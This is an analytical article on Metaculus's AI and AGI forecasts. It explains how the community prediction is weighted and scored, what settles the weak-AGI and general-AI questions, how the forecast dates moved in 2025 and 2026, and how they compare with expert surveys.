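# Metaculus's AI forecasts: what the community predicts and how far to rely on it

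## What Metaculus's AI page contains and how its forecasts are made

Metaculus is a public forecasting website. Its users assign probabilities to future events, such as elections and epidemics, and the site combines their answers to each question into a single figure called the community prediction. Journalists and researchers often cite its AI forecasts as a summary of informed opinion, especially those for two questions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means AI with the full range of human mental abilities, though definitions differ.

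The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI and other powerful technologies. In 2022 Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to stated public purposes as well as to its owners' interests. It received $5.5 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

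Anyone can sign up and forecast, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains, and nobody has to stake anything. In a prediction market, by contrast, traders buy and sell contracts, and the price serves as the forecast. Metaculus users mostly compete for scores, medals and a place on a leaderboard, though some tournaments pay cash prizes. In August 2025, for instance, Metaculus' *News* advertised $5,000 for the best comments in a tournament called AI Pathways.

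Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of AI researchers or of the public. The *FAQ* lists effective altruism, a movement much concerned with the dangers of AI, among Metaculus's main subject areas, alongside health and geopolitics. This probably influences who forecasts AGI there.

### The questions

This section uses June and October 2026 copies of Metaculus' listings of AI and AGI questions in place of the site's AI landing page. Most of the questions fall into five groups. The examples below come from the October listing of AGI questions, except for the two on chips and law, which come from the broader AI listing in June.

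| Group | Example | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival dates | When will someone first build, test and announce a general AI system? | about 1,900 |
| Benchmark scores | What is the highest score any AI will reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of abstract puzzles? | 755 |
| Chips and compute | Will a Chinese firm place a large order for Chinese-made AI chips before 2027? | 70 |
| Law and governance | Will the US pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030? | 59 |
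| The world after AGI | How many people will infectious disease kill each year, per 100,000, five years after AGI? | 14 |

Some questions don't fit neatly into these groups, such as those about company revenue or whether an AI-made song will reach the Billboard Hot 100. The October listing also includes a question about how full Italy's gas stores would be in May 2026, apparently because the data source is abbreviated AGSI.

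Far fewer people forecast on the lesser-known questions than on the famous ones. The general AI question had about 1,900 forecasters and the easier "weakly general" one about 1,800. Many of the questions on life after AGI had fewer than fifty. Nine people had forecast whether the top two AI labs would together pass a trillion dollars in yearly revenue in 2030, and three had forecast whether governments would nationalize any of a list of AI companies. The revenue question still had a headline percentage, in the same format as everything else on the page, so anyone citing a Metaculus number on AI should check the forecaster count first.

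Many of the questions began in themed collections. The Future of AI series, which started in January 2024 and runs until 2048, covers subjects including frontier models, the labs' safety teams and the EU's AI Act. Metaculus' *Future of AI* credits its key questions to Arb Research, a research consultancy. According to *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research*, a Metaculus analyst developed a subset of Arb's list into questions for the site. The AI 2027 series (2025) takes its questions from a scenario of that name about very rapid AI progress. Older collections are narrower. Metaculus' *AI Training and Compute* has 23 questions on the cost, size and design of large models, Metaculus' *AGI Outcomes* has 56 on the long-run results of AGI, and Metaculus' *AI Safety* covers near-term risks and progress in reducing them. Many of the chip questions come from a tournament that Metaculus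 ran in support of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to *Metaculus launches round 2 of the Chinese AI Chips Tournament*.

By mid-2026, the site's menu had separate entries for two newer projects, the Labor Hub and FutureEval. The Labor Hub covers work and employment, and FutureEval measures how well AI systems forecast. The Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reproduces Metaculus's comparison of these systems with the community and with Pro Forecasters, people with strong records whom Metaculus pays to forecast. Metaculus has also tried combining many small questions into an index to cover topics too vague for a single question. *The State of Metaculus* describes the first index as a measure of how ready the world is for AGI. Each question in an index has a weight and a direction, and the direction determines whether a rise in the question's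 forecast raises or lowers the index.

### What settles a question

Staff write many of the questions, and users can propose others, which moderators select and edit. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine when it is settled and with what answer. Only the site's administrators can settle a question, and they go by these criteria. The question page also has background text to inform forecasters, but the criteria take precedence where the two conflict. The title doesn't affect how a question is settled, so someone forecasting the arrival of "general AI" is forecasting when a particular list of conditions will be met.

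When a question's criteria fail, Metaculus can declare it ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. One question asked when a fusion reactor would reach ignition but did not specify what counted as ignition, so the site scored nobody on it.

Annulment is also routine for conditional questions, which ask for a forecast assuming that something else does or does not happen first. Metaculus asked twelve forecasters when AIs would become capable of developing AI software, once assuming that the US would restrict computing power before 2026 and once assuming that it would not. By the question's terms, the US did not restrict computing power in that time, so Metaculus annulled the first version and left the second open.

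### Entering a forecast

On a yes-or-no question, the forecaster moves a slider to a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. On a date question, the forecaster uses sliders to make a curve showing how likely each possible date is. One slider sets the peak of the curve and others set its shape. A forecaster who expects one of two distinct outcomes, such as AGI very soon or not for decades, can add a second curve with its own weight, and can use up to five curves in all. The site then displays the dates by which the forecast gives a 25%, 50% (the median) and 75% chance that the event will have happened. If the question has an open upper bound, the forecaster can also assign some probability to dates beyond the end of the scale.

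People lose interest in questions or forget about them, so Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its owner updates or reaffirms it. Users can change that percentage in their settings. By default, an untouched forecast lasts about five weeks on a question that is open for a year. On a question open for thirty years it lasts three years, so a forecast about AI can be well out of date before it is withdrawn.

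Metaculus hides the community prediction on a new question for a while so that the first few answers do not anchor the rest. After that, anyone can see it before forecasting, as is now the case for both AGI questions, which opened in 2020. The 1,900 forecasts are therefore not all independent, and outsiders cannot tell how many are small adjustments to the displayed prediction.

### From many forecasts to one

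Metaculus computes the community prediction from each person's latest forecast, leaving out forecasts by bots. It numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. On a yes-or-no question, it then sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and takes the weighted median, which is the forecast at which the running total of weight passes half the overall weight.

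Suppose five people have forecast whether an AI law will pass. Their forecasts, from oldest to newest, are 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 60%.

| Forecast (oldest first) | Weight, e^√n | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.72 | 9% |
| 30% | 4.11 | 14% |
| 40% | 5.65 | 19% |
| 70% | 7.39 | 25% |
| 60% | 9.36 | 32% |

The three lowest forecasts, 20%, 30% and 40%, together account for about 43% of the weight. Adding the next one up, 60%, brings the total to 75%, past the halfway mark, so the community prediction is 60%. An ordinary median would have been 40%, so giving recent forecasts more weight raised the result by twenty points. Extreme forecasts have little effect. If the fourth person had said 99% instead of 70%, the result would still be 60%.

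The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so they would be the same if the five people had forecast in the same order over five years instead of five hours.

The formula gives recent forecasts so much weight that the forecaster count can be misleading. Metaculus designed the weights so that, on a question with N forecasters, roughly √N of them have to forecast or update before the community prediction changes substantially. For N = 1,900, that is about 44 people. If all 1,900 forecasts were still standing, the newest sixty or so would carry half the total weight. On the nine-person revenue question, the newest three would carry more than half. The choice is defensible because, in a fast-moving field, last week's forecast is probably worth more than one from 2021. But the headline date on the general AI question mostly reflects the people who have forecast or updated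 lately, so it can move when different people take part, even if nobody has changed their mind.

For date questions, Metaculus applies the same weights to each forecaster's whole probability curve and combines the curves into one. It takes the median date from the combined curve, along with the middle-half range, which runs from the 25% date to the 75% date. A wide range can mean that each forecaster is unsure, or that half are confident of 2028 and the other half of 2045, and readers can't tell which from the range alone.

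The calculation does not take forecasters' past accuracy into account. Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a figure that did, the Metaculus Prediction, which used a statistical model to adjust and weight each user's forecasts. Retiring it seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. In Metaculus's comparison of questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the plain community prediction 0.108. The Brier score measures error in yes-or-no forecasts as the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

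### How the site scores forecasters

Track records still matter to forecasters, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains how the site keeps them. Metaculus calculates two scores, both based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the true outcome. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one would earn 100. If the law in the example passes, the person who said 70% gets about +49 and the person who said 20% gets −132. The penalty grows steeply as p approaches zero, down to −897 for someone who gave 0.1% to an event that happened.

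The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between that person's log score (here the natural logarithm of p) and each of the others'. In the example, the 70% forecaster gets about +70 and the 20% forecaster about −86. The five Peer scores add up to zero.

Metaculus uses logarithmic scoring because forecasters can expect their best score by entering the probability they actually believe. By Metaculus's figures, someone who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect an average Baseline score of +28 by entering 80%, but only +24 by entering 70% and +21 by entering 90%. A simpler rule, such as awarding points equal to the probability given to the right answer, would reward people for exaggerating their confidence.

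Both scores are averages over the whole time a question is open, so a good forecast earns more points if it is made early, and a forecaster who joins halfway gets no points for the first half. Metaculus can't calculate the scores until the question resolves. For tournaments with prizes, it adds up each entrant's Peer scores and divides the money in proportion to the square of the total. Entrants with a negative total get nothing.

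### Key factors

Many questions have a short list of "key factors" below them, which are things that users think could move the forecast. Users attach these factors to their comments and vote on how much impact each one has. A low vote counts as 2, a moderate one as 3 and a high one as 5. The votes help decide which comments Metaculus features each week, but they aren't used to calculate the community prediction.

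The quality of the listed factors varies widely. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, holds a copy of the AGI listing from March 2026. Under the weakly general AI question, one factor with an upward arrow was AI agents that can reliably work through more than fifty steps, with published tests to show it. Another, with a downward arrow, combined delays in connecting data centers to the power grid with export controls on advanced chips and memory. Both are real considerations, stated concisely. Between them was an entry about China starting a war with "the land of Taiwan" before the AI arrives, which may be serious or a joke. A question on whether there will be a universal basic income five years after AGI listed "well being of people" as a factor, without indicating which way it should move the forecast.

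## The case for citing the forecasts: what they say and who uses them

Other sources of AGI forecasts have problems too. *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews them for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, much of it about the risks of AI, and considers no group's forecasts especially reliable. The heads of AI companies see new models before anyone else, but they are also raising money. AI researchers know the technology, but expertise in one kind of algorithm doesn't necessarily make someone a good judge of where the whole field is going. In a large 2022 survey, researchers thought AI would be able to write simple Python code by around 2027. 80,000 Hours reckons it was able to do so by 2024 at the latest.

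Metaculus offers forecasting skill rather than AI expertise. Its users publicly predict dates and probabilities, and the site scores them when a question resolves. 80,000 Hours says these combined forecasts have a good record on near-term political and economic events. Anyone who thinks the combined forecast is wrong can sign up and shift it by adding their own, which they can't do with a survey or an interview with a chief executive. Scoring is a weaker reason to trust the AGI forecasts than election forecasts, because both AGI questions were still open in autumn 2026 and nobody had yet been scored on either.

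The forecasts are also current, because Metaculus users can change theirs on the day a new model comes out. Survey answers can go out of date quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the researchers' survey, the median date for AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people came forward by 13 years. 80,000 Hours also cites 33 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on world events, who gave AGI a 25% chance by about 2048. They used the same definition as Metaculus's general AI question, but they answered in 2022, before ChatGPT changed many people's minds.

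Metaculus posed its weak AGI question because experts disagreed about the timing. The question's background text (Metaculus, 2023) cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth didn't expect even odds until 2100 or later. Another survey produced a middle-half range from 2040 to well past 2100. Metaculus hoped its users could narrow the range, and they have. By autumn 2026, the middle-half range on the general AI question was about eight and a half years wide. A narrower range is more useful to planners if the forecast is right, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is right.

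A planner may care more about the early end of the range than the middle. 80,000 Hours compares its groups of forecasters on the date by which each gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving. It also argues that a lack of consensus is no excuse for inaction, just as you would still worry about your plane if only 30% of experts said it was going to explode.

### The latest AGI dates

In early December 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* showed a median date of 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. The most recent readings with ranges are a little older, probably from late October. Metaculus then gave these figures:

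| Question | 25% date | Median date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| General AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |

The forecast date for general AI moved almost seven months earlier in what was probably about six weeks. The community also gave a one-in-four chance that general AI would not arrive until after October 2036, a figure that rarely appears in headlines.

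If the readings date from October, the 25% date for weak AGI had already passed. The readings may instead date from July, but stale forecasts could also explain the result. Because both AGI questions stay open until about 2200, the site's withdrawal rule lets an untouched forecast stand for roughly 18 years. A user who put a high probability on summer 2026 and never returned would still be raising the community's probability for that period. The site gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

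### How the dates have moved

Metaculus's forecast date for general AI has moved about forty years earlier since 2020, mostly before 2025. At one point The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a median of October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. More recent figures include two from the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*.

| Time of reading | Median date | Years away | Middle-half range | Source |
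|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 | | 80,000 Hours |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 | | 80,000 Hours |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 | | 80,000 Hours |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 | March 2029 to June 2041 | Metaculus |
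| October 2026 (probably) | 8 November 2030 | 4.0 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | 3.4 | | Metaculus |

The first and last exact dates in the table, from the February 2025 and December 2026 readings, are eleven days apart. Between those readings, the median moved more than three and a half years later and then back again, so comparing only the two would miss the change.

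The size of the 2025 delay depends on the starting point. The podcast measured from July 2031 and called it a two-and-a-half-year extension. Measured from the February copy, the delay was more than a year longer than that. The ranges held up much better than the medians. Every later median in the table falls inside the February 2025 range. Anyone who had quoted that forecast as "between late 2026 and 2038, with even odds by 2030" would have had little to correct.

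The forecast for weak AGI moved differently. Anthony (2020) put the question to the Metaculus community in January 2020, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. In January 2025 the median forecast was 11 December 2026. It moved to 2 May 2027 in July 2025, 17 October 2027 in late October, and 23 June 2028 in June 2026. The forecast date therefore stayed about two years away for a year and a half, and started to come closer only after June 2026. In the autumn reading it was about ten months away, if that reading is from October.

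### Why the date slipped in 2025 and came back in 2026

In the episode that supplied two of the figures above, 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin tried to explain the 2025 slide. Companies had started training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work. The models got much better at mathematics, but the improvement didn't carry over to tasks such as booking a flight.

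Much of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models more time to think. That costs money on every question, and the world didn't have enough chips to increase thinking time by the same factor again. Wiblin adds that people began to take some older worries more seriously: models impressed in demonstrations but changed few workplaces, and they didn't learn on the job as a new employee does.

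These are reasons for a general change of mood in the AI world, which 80,000 Hours measures using the Metaculus date. Forecasters don't have to give reasons, so only the timing connects these ones to the Metaculus forecast. Wiblin wasn't sure of the explanation either, because AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before and had always found something else to scale up.

A change in the mix of forecasters may also have moved the median. The general AI question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 by the end of October. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, those 300 or so newcomers could easily have moved the median by themselves.

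AI progress did not slow down while the forecast date was slipping. The podcast cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure. On that index, the best available model improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and the models of 2025 were on the faster trend. Wiblin also describes forecasts made at the start of 2025 by people who expected rapid progress. Their forecasts were about right on benchmark scores but much too low on revenue. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the companies reached $30 billion.

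A later date doesn't strictly contradict any of this. Someone could watch benchmark scores rise on schedule and still conclude that benchmarks measure less of the distance to AGI than they had thought. That is a fair defense of the 2025 forecasts, but one of the supporting arguments has since weakened. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a follow-up episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin retracted much of the point about thinking time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had found that a model's cost to complete a task stayed at around 3% of a human's, even as the tasks got longer. The models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

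Todd (2026) goes further in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, arguing that nearly every group underestimated progress over the preceding 18 months, with superforecasters and the general public furthest off. If that is right, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved in the wrong direction for much of 2025.

The follow-up episode also covers the start of the swing back toward earlier dates. In December 2025 programmers found that AI agents could suddenly handle sizable projects alone, and the leading companies' revenue then grew even faster than optimists had predicted. In response, Wiblin moved his own expected date about a year earlier, a change he thought was fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely.

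Metaculus forecasters were slower to change their forecasts. Their date for general AI came forward by only nine months between January and 20 June 2026, then by nearly three years between June and December. Wiblin's account ends in early July, so it can't explain most of the second shift. But it suggests that the community took half a year or more to respond fully to news that had already changed minds elsewhere, unless the forecasters were responding to something later.

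### Other forecasts

The table lists some of the lesser-known forecasts. Metaculus showed the last three in June 2026, and the others come from the same autumn listing as the AGI ranges.

| Question | Forecast | Middle-half range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI | 28.1 | 8.45 to 117 | 357 |
| Will humans be extinct five years after AGI? | 1% | | 168 |
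| World economic growth per year, five years after AGI | 7.4% | 3.4% to 11.6% | 35 |
| Share of the US population in work, five years after AGI | 39.7% | 17.7% to 55.6% | 28 |
| Will the group that develops the first AGI be part of a for-profit corporation? | 87% | | 129 |
| Launch of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project toward AGI | 19 February 2028 | July 2026 to July 2033 | 91 |
| Will an AI beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030? | 98% | | 185 |
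| Will the US pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030? | 85% | | 59 |
| Will a Chinese firm place a large order for Chinese-made AI chips before 2027? | 90% | | 70 |

Together, the economic forecasts imply an upheaval. Around 60% of American adults have had jobs in recent years, so a fall to 40% within five years of AGI would be far larger than the drop in any modern recession. But only 28 people contributed to that forecast, and the middle half of their predictions ranges from mass unemployment to near-normal employment.

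The superintelligence forecast doesn't fit well with the two AGI dates. Read literally, the forecasts put superintelligence in January 2030, 28 months after the weak AGI median of September 2027 but ten months before the general AI median in the same listing. The discrepancy was larger in October 2025, when the forecast for the superintelligence question, casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, stood at about 33 months. That implied superintelligence in mid-2030, three years before general AI.

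Medians don't add up exactly, and very different numbers of people answered the two questions. The general AI question also requires robotic skills, which a superintelligent program might not have. Still, a writer who quotes the three numbers side by side as a timeline may be presenting a sequence that few of the forecasters believe.

The 1% chance of extinction needs the most care. In October 2025 Metaculus also listed a question, with 104 forecasters, on how the existential risk from AGI depends on when it arrives. They put the risk at 40% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029 and 29% if it arrives in the 2030s. Existential risk usually includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control, and that question's title sets no five-year limit. These differences explain some of the gap between 1% and the higher figures, but probably not all of it, because those figures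 are roughly 30 to 40 times as large.

The scoring rules are another likely cause. Logarithmic scores normally reward forecasters for entering the probability they believe. On this question, though, nobody will be alive to receive points if humans are extinct five years after AGI, so a forecaster who cares about points should enter the lowest probability the site allows, whatever they believe.

### How people cite the AGI dates

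Metaculus displays the names of Forbes, Scientific American, Time, Vox, Yale News and Nature at the foot of its pages. Press reports are sometimes careful with the forecasts. The Decoder told its readers what the general AI question requires, including a robot that can assemble a car from instructions, before giving the date. But it then misdescribed the median by writing that the community "currently expects this AGI to be unveiled in October 2031". The median means only that the community thought a later date as likely as an earlier one. The range was many years wide, so few forecasters would have thought that particular month likely.

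PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, cites Metaculus's weak AGI question in *Timelines to AGI*. It gives the forecast in one line, as a "50% chance of a weak AGI being publicly known by 2027", without explaining what "weak" means. It sets this figure beside forecasts by two prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio (2028 to 2043) and Geoffrey Hinton (2028 to 2053). The comparison is little evidence that Metaculus forecasters expect AGI sooner than either scientist does, because Bengio's dates are a 90% confidence interval for a different kind of system. PauseAI warns that prediction is difficult and that experts' past predictions about AI turned out too optimistic.

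The podcast wrongly calls Metaculus a prediction market, but its use of the date to track sentiment is reasonable. The July 2031 and November 2033 figures show that people who follow AI became less excited during 2025, even if both are wrong about AGI.

80,000 Hours is more careful in its written review. It reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2029 and an even chance by 2033, and that both dates had moved two years later over the previous year. It criticizes the definition of AGI as too strict in some ways and too loose in others, says the forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI, and warns that skill at predicting next year's politics may not extend to unprecedented events. After reviewing five groups, including Metaculus, it concludes that expert opinion can neither rule out AGI before 2030 nor establish that it is coming.

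Even so, the review lags behind Metaculus's forecasts. Its text has the February 2026 figures, but the summary table near the end still lists the January 2025 forecast of a 25% chance by 2027. The caption on its opening graph says the estimate has fallen to five years, while the text puts it at about seven. By early December 2026 the text was out of date too, because the live median had moved earlier, to April 2030.

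## The objection that the AGI dates answer a narrower question

The conditions that settle Metaculus's two AGI questions are much narrower than AI matching humans at everything, so people who see only the titles may think the dates predict more than they do.

Each question lists four conditions. According to Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a typical college-educated person could easily meet the conditions for weak AGI. Only some people could meet the harder conditions for general AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the general AI question on a site where people bet with play money, lists those conditions in full.

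| | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test as hard as the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test using text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd sentences | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects |
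| Mathematics and code | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding test, at the first attempt |
| Play and handiwork | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions |

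In a Turing test, a judge chats with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A Winograd sentence contains an ambiguous pronoun. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the machine has to work out that "it" means the trophy. The SAT is an American college entrance exam.

A single "unified" system has to meet all four conditions. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This rule stops a developer from attaching a game-playing program to a chatbot and calling the result general.

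Press coverage can make the question's list of tasks sound broader than it is. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* says a weakly general AI should manage "all the tasks that a typical college graduate can easily perform", but the question requires only four such tasks. In a March 2023 comment on the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, David Mathers objected that the definitions don't require anything inherently transformative, such as automating all labor.

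The tasks are also short, so a system could pass every test and still be unable to run a month-long project. On the other hand, an AI that did most office work would not count as general AI if it couldn't control a robot's hands.

### The weak AGI list in late 2026

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, argued that the 1984 Atari game was the only weak AGI criterion left to meet. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarizes his post on X, in which he credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) describes a second post, from March, in which he added that Metaculus forecasters nevertheless expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated article, quotes Mollick's remark that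 the labs "could do the funniest thing right now", presumably meaning that a lab could bring about weak AGI by teaching a chatbot to play the game.

The Winograd condition is probably the safest of Mollick's three, although GPT-3 is a weak example of a model that meets it. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored about 78% on WinoGrande, the test the question suggests. Models have improved so much since then that a late-2026 model would be very unlikely to fail for lack of ability.

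The mathematics is even less of an obstacle. The question gives 600 as the 75th-percentile score in 2016, and OpenAI reported a score of about 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the top tier of FrontierMath, a far harder test.

But the SAT condition also requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train models on web text that very likely includes more old exams than that, and they rarely publish the full contents. A model that can solve research problems could therefore fail the condition only because of its training data. Some copies of the question omit this clause, so people who have read different copies may disagree about whether any current model qualifies.

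Montezuma's Revenge is hard because the player has to find keys and avoid traps, with few points along the way to show that a plan is working. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, without any training on the game, correctly identified the goal, such as fetching a key, but couldn't carry out the moves. It scored 0, against 4,753 for a human.

A year later, models were much better at learning unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a benchmark of game-like environments that the AI has to work out for itself. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

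This suggests that AI systems should no longer have serious trouble working out what to do in Montezuma's Revenge. It is weaker evidence that they can play the game, because ARC's environments wait for the player to act, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. Still, the Atari condition looks much closer to being met than it did when GPT-4o scored zero.

Mollick's complaint about the forecast date makes more sense given how the four conditions combine. Suppose a forecaster thinks each condition has an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2027. If the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all four by then would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Better models help with every condition, so the combined chance should be between 41% and 80%. But the date for meeting all four depends mostly on the slowest condition, and progress on the other three may barely change it.

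The robotics condition in the general AI question will probably be the last to be met. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, an analysis by Alvin Ånestrand found that AI is closest to meeting the language and reasoning conditions. To meet the robotics condition, a robot would need to assemble the model car, or do something sufficiently similar, only once.

### The Turing test and who judges it

Mollick's claim about the Turing test is the hardest of the three to accept. It probably rests on a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego. Students and people recruited online chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a character.

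The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, was tougher. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes finals with four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win the silver medal. The organizers dropped the judges in 2019 and then stopped holding the contest, so nobody can now win the prize the question refers to.

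That left Metaculus's administrators to decide what an equivalent test would be. They noted that judges in earlier contests had asked the programs Winograd questions, and ruled that the condition meant an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. A five-minute test with students as judges probably doesn't meet that standard.

The Loebner essay calls this the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep testing it, and some weak points have little to do with intelligence. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a program which knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. A judge could also ask how to make a chemical weapon and see whether the reply sounds like a company's safety policy. Developers could probably train these habits away, but they have little commercial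 reason to build a chatbot that convincingly denies being a chatbot.

A lab could settle either AGI question without a public test by making a "confident credible statement" that an existing system meets the criteria. A general announcement that AGI has arrived doesn't count. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

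If people dispute whether a system qualifies as weak AGI, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. On the general AI question, the same kind of vote can decide the outcome even without a demonstration or a developer's claim. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting how three people will interpret the rules.

The official date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the panel votes years later. Some forecasters may expect a panel to rule eventually that an existing system qualified, which may help explain why the autumn forecast gave weak AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving by a date that had probably passed.

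The rules also differ slightly between copies of the general AI question. The Manifold copy requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average, while a March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page requires only the average. Even an excellent model could miss 75% in some subjects, especially virology, because researchers have found many faulty questions in them.

It isn't clear how many forecasters are thinking about these details. Metaculus lists twelve key factors on the newest copy of the general AI question, including regulation and funding, but none mentions robots or Turing tests. The list is only a rough guide to what 1,900 people have in mind, but it fits the suspicion that many are forecasting their own idea of AGI.

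### A panel with a different definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date for a different milestone. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

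The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, they expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. In June 2026 the Metaculus date for general AI was February 2033, about 17 years before the experts' date.

Even that understates the difference, because the 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two separate answers.

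The institute's milestone is easier than Metaculus's in that it doesn't require a robot. But it covers whole occupations, and a system that does very well on a law exam may still be unable to do a lawyer's job. The broader scope could account for many of the extra years.

The groups also differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 selected experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, alongside superforecasters. Metaculus forecasters decide for themselves whether to take part. Asking the same people both questions would be the best way to separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the group.

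Metaculus's pair of questions comes fairly close to doing that, because both draw on roughly the same community. In June 2026 the general AI date was more than four and a half years after the weak AGI date, and in the autumn listing it was about three years after. Changing the definition can therefore move the date by several years when the crowd stays roughly the same. A 17-year gap would require a much harder definition, a more skeptical group or both.

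The panel's later date isn't necessarily more reliable. The same survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would take, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That fits Todd's finding that most groups underestimated recent progress.

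### The case for fixed criteria

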